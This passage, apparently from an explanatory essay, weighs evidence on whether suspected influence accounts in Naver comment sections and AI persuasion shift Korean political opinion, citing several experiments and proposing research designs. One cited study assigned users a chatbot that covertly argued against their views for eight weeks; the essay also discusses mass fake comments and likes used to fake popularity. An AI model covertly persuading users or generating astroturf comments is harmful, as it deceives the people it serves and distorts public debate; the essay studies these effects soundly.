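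The method would be difficult to apply to most of the comments in the KAIST study, because other Koreans were already using the same words, for example to call a president a liar. But some claims are more distinctive, such as one suspected account's assertion in 2023 that a royal palace in Seoul belonged to Chinese civilisation. Researchers could find the first suspected accounts to make such a claim and then count how often ordinary accounts mentioned it over the following week. They would also have to check for other sources, because the suspected accounts might only have been early to repeat something from a television programme that evening.

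### Changing what people think

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested directly whether chatbots change people's beliefs. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, but then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

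Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views differ. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, the covert argument produced a change of 1 percentage point and the open conversation a change of 21. If the groups were of equal size, each had a little over 1,000 people, and chance alone would often produce a difference of 0.034. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would reduce the role of chance, but the covert effect was tiny at best.

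One point can still matter, since Yoon Suk-yeol won the 2022 presidential election by less than that. But the experiment measured opinions about a policy, which may change more easily than votes. An operation on Naver would also have to reach a large part of the electorate for weeks to move the national result by a point.

A comment section could be more or less persuasive than a chatbot. The covert chatbot could try to persuade users only after they mentioned the policy, while readers who scroll below an article about the president immediately see comments about the president. But a comment cannot respond to a reader's views or objections, and the next comment may contradict it.

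Other experiments give some idea of how much less persuasive a message is without conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people in Britain either talked to a model or read a single message it had written. Conversation was 41% more persuasive with one model (2.94 percentage points) and 52% more persuasive with another (3.60 points). These figures imply that the written messages alone moved opinion by about 7 points. That is a large effect for something people only read, but participants in an experiment have a reason to read the message, while Naver's readers may skim 20 comments on the way to the next article.

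In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations and found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. Its advantage seemed to come from supplying more information more quickly. Coached experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. Since comments are short anyway, AI might not write much more persuasive ones than people do, and its main benefit to an operator is probably the number it can produce.

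Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects in such studies have not appeared in the real world. This is a reasonable argument against expecting fluent bots to swing elections, but it is weaker evidence that they have no effect, because a half-point shift would be very hard to detect among everything else that happens in a campaign.

Comments might also change what readers think other people believe. In *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, DiResta says that large numbers of fake likes and shares can make a position seem more popular than it is. A Naver reader who sees the same complaint at the top of every thread might keep their own opinion but conclude that most of the country disagrees, and then say less about politics at work.

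Researchers could test this without identifying any foreign agents. They could show Korean readers the same article with no comments, with a random selection of ordinary comments, or with ordinary comments and some from suspected accounts. They would then ask the readers for their own opinions and to estimate how many other Koreans shared them. A fourth version, with equally hostile comments from ordinary accounts, would show whether the suspected accounts had any effect beyond that of the anger already common on Naver.
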